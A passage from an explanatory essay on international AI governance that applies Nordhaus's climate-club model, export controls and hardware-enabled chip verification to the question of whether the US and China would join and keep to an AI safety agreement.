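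The government has some power over American developers without a new law. In June 2026, export controls took two of Anthropic's models off the market by barring foreign nationals from using them. OpenAI made significant changes to one of its own models at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies called the demands excessive. Officials could use the same power against a developer that refused to be tested, though it is crude and comes with no published safety standard.

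### Nordhaus's climate club

A government that can't order a foreign developer to join may still be able to make staying out expensive. In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus described how this might work for climate policy. Countries in the club agree to charge a minimum price for carbon emissions. They also put a uniform tariff on all imports from countries outside the club, regardless of how much pollution was caused by making them.

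Nordhaus simulated the choices of 15 regions at carbon prices from $12.50 to $100 a ton and tariffs on non-members from zero to 10%. Without a tariff, no club survived at any carbon price, because every region preferred to let the others pay. At the lower carbon prices, a tariff of a few per cent was enough to bring in all or nearly all of the regions. At $100 a ton, even a 10% tariff was not enough, which shows that a club with stricter requirements needs a heavier penalty for staying out.

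The tariff works because members can impose it on outsiders but not on one another. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues distinguish public goods from club goods, which many can share but whose owners can exclude others. A stable climate is a public good, so members cannot make a country join by threatening to exclude it from that benefit. Nordhaus adds a benefit they can withhold, which is tariff-free trade. The threat of a tariff is also believable, because a country usually gains from imposing a small one.

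### What would take the place of the tariff?

Governments could deny an outsider at least four things.

| What governments could deny | Which outsiders would suffer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Those that can't make or buy good substitutes | Smuggling, and lost sales for the chip makers |
| Cloud computing | Those that rent their computing power | Developers with their own data centres don't need it |
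| Customers | Those that sell in the club's markets | Doesn't affect a military laboratory |
| Public contracts | Those that sell to governments | Small beside the prize for being first |

Access to customers is the closest match for Nordhaus's tariff, and Worley's example gives a rough idea of how large the club would have to be. Suppose the rival holds back and a racer would win a share *s* of the $4 trillion world market. If the club shuts the racer out of a fraction *m* of that market, the racer makes 4*s*(1 − *m*) − 1, in trillions of dollars, instead of the 1 it would make by joining. Staying out pays only if

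*m* < 1 − 1/(2*s*)

If the racer would take 60% of the market, a club covering a sixth of the market is enough to make joining the better choice. That is roughly the EU's share of the world economy. If the racer would take everything, the club has to cover half, which is slightly more than the combined share of the EU and the United States. These figures leave out what a developer gains from using a powerful model itself rather than selling it.

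Hassabis's plan would use the American market in this way once its tests became compulsory. The tests would apply to open and closed frontier models from every country.

Where governments have acted, they have restricted access to chips and cloud computing. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule to close a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in other countries. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, the rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Moonshot expects that losing this access would at least double the time between its major models, which suggests that the penalty is heavy.

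But the chip rule differs from a climate club because a Chinese developer can't escape it by accepting safety rules. The Montreal Protocol did not penalise outsiders that kept to its limits. The chip rule applies to Moonshot because the company is Chinese, so it slows Moonshot down without giving it a reason to join a safety body. To give it one, the United States would have to offer chip licences to Chinese developers that let inspectors in. That would supply computing power to a military rival, which the controls are meant to prevent.

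American policy has also been inconsistent. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 advanced chips to Chinese buyers, including Tencent and Alibaba, but that none had been shipped. Congress is now considering a permanent ban on selling or renting the most advanced chips to China. Such a ban would give up leverage, since China would have nothing to gain by changing its behaviour.

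### Where national law runs out

Chinese developers can decline to sell in the United States. According to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, argues that security comes from giving people broad access to AI, which is close to the opposite of Hassabis's approach. A company that holds this view and has a large home market may accept losing American customers.

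State projects are even harder to compel. A government can exempt its own military laboratory from its safety law, as the EU has done for military AI in general. A laboratory run by another government has no customers to lose and may get priority for whatever chips that government can obtain.

Secret development is a problem even within a government's own country. Large data centres are difficult to hide, but nobody can tell from the outside whether one is training a new model or answering customers' questions. Embedded evaluators could find out, which is a good reason to make Amodei's third principle compulsory, though they could do so only in buildings they are allowed to enter.

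The European Commission can order a company to withdraw an open-weight model from Europe, but the order won't remove copies people have already downloaded. Compelling a developer therefore does little good once it has released the weights.

### Could the chips do the checking?

An agreement between countries needs some way to detect cheating abroad. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes building one into AI chips. Each chip would carry a second processor, in a tamper-resistant case, to monitor what the chip was doing. A data centre's operator could then prove how much computation a training run had used, or which safety tests the developer had run, without revealing the model.

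One version of the device only reports, so a country could still break the agreement, but the others would see either the breach or a refusal to report. The other version enforces the rules itself, for example by blocking the training of a model above a certain size until it has passed a test.

Neither reporting nor enforcement by the chip is clearly safer. If an agreement based on reporting broke down, every country would still have unrestricted chips and could start racing immediately. Enforcement by the chip prevents that, but a country that found a flaw and bypassed the rules could race while everyone else's chips remained restricted.

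Both versions assume a great deal of cooperation:

- Rival countries would have to trust the same design, perhaps by having each bloc supply its own processor for every chip.
- Inspectors would watch the factories. If they examined one chip in every thousand, they would have a 63% chance of catching a batch of 1,000 compromised ones.
- An international register would list the chips, the factories and the data centres, and inspectors would visit them at random.
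- Governments would take a census of older chips that lack the device.

Aarne and Petrie think the census could find most of the older chips, because a few large companies own them. They concede that it would be very difficult to prove that no government had a secret data centre. The device also can't force anyone to use it, so if a country refuses to report, the others must again rely on sanctions and threats. Verification therefore does little to bring in a government that doesn't want an agreement, though it helps those that want one but don't trust each other.

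### Would a country join, and would it stay?

Aarne and Petrie also calculate when two countries would keep to such an agreement. Cooperation is worth 1 to each of them. Winning the race is worth *W*, and losing it or suffering a catastrophe is worth nothing. If racing causes a catastrophe with probability *p*, and the first country to cheat then wins with probability *c*, cheating is worth

*W*(1 − *p*)*c*

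Both countries keep to the agreement if this is less than 1. In their example, winning is worth 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe is 10%, so a country gains by cheating only if doing so gives it more than a 74% chance of winning. Fast detection keeps *c* close to one half, well below that limit. But if winning is worth 2, the limit falls to 56%. Cheating never pays if *p* is above 1 − 1/*W*, which is 33% in the first case and 50% in the second. (The paper misprints this threshold as 1/*W*.)

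By the same formula, the country in the lead is harder to recruit. A leader with an 80% chance of winning would expect 1.08 from racing and 1 from joining, so it would stay out. It would join if it thought the risk of catastrophe was 17% rather than 10%. A country with only a 20% chance of winning would expect 0.27 from racing, so it should accept almost any agreement that treats it fairly.

Judging by these numbers, the United States could be the reluctant party if it is the leader. Americans debating the issue usually assume that China would be. Sacks, for example, thinks China is "very unlikely" to join a global agreement (Townhall, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*, 2026).

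### The British proposal and China

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and plans to use that role to seek a "Manchester Compact". According to the UK Prime Minister's Office, the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

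The G20 is a sensible place to start, since the United States and China both belong to it. But it works by consensus and can't enforce its agreements, so the compact alone would be another voluntary arrangement, this time among countries. The compact could still lead to firmer rules if governments wrote its principles into their own laws.

There is some reason to expect China to take part. It has less computing power than the United States, so it has more to gain from a slower race. Chinese developers have already signed safety promises much like those of Western companies. And in September, when Xi Jinping visited Washington, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. But a hotline does not weaken either country's position in the race, so it is weak evidence about whether either would accept a limit.

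The case against is that China may not be offered a fair agreement. Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". The Chinese government could see that as being asked to stay in second place. Aarne and Petrie expect a country that is behind to want the balance of power preserved, perhaps through shared access to the best models. They expect the leading country to offer much less, such as a promise not to use AI to undermine other countries' nuclear deterrents.

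China may also rate its chances of winning more highly than Americans do. If it gave itself an even chance, racing would be worth 0.68 to it in the same model, and it would reject any agreement worth less. Progress like Kimi K3's and reports that Huawei's chips are improving make such optimism easier.

If China's government agreed, it could probably compel its own developers with little trouble. It has already turned an industry pledge on recommendation algorithms into binding rules. The American government would first have to get a law through Congress, or promise China that Meta and SpaceX would hold back voluntarily.
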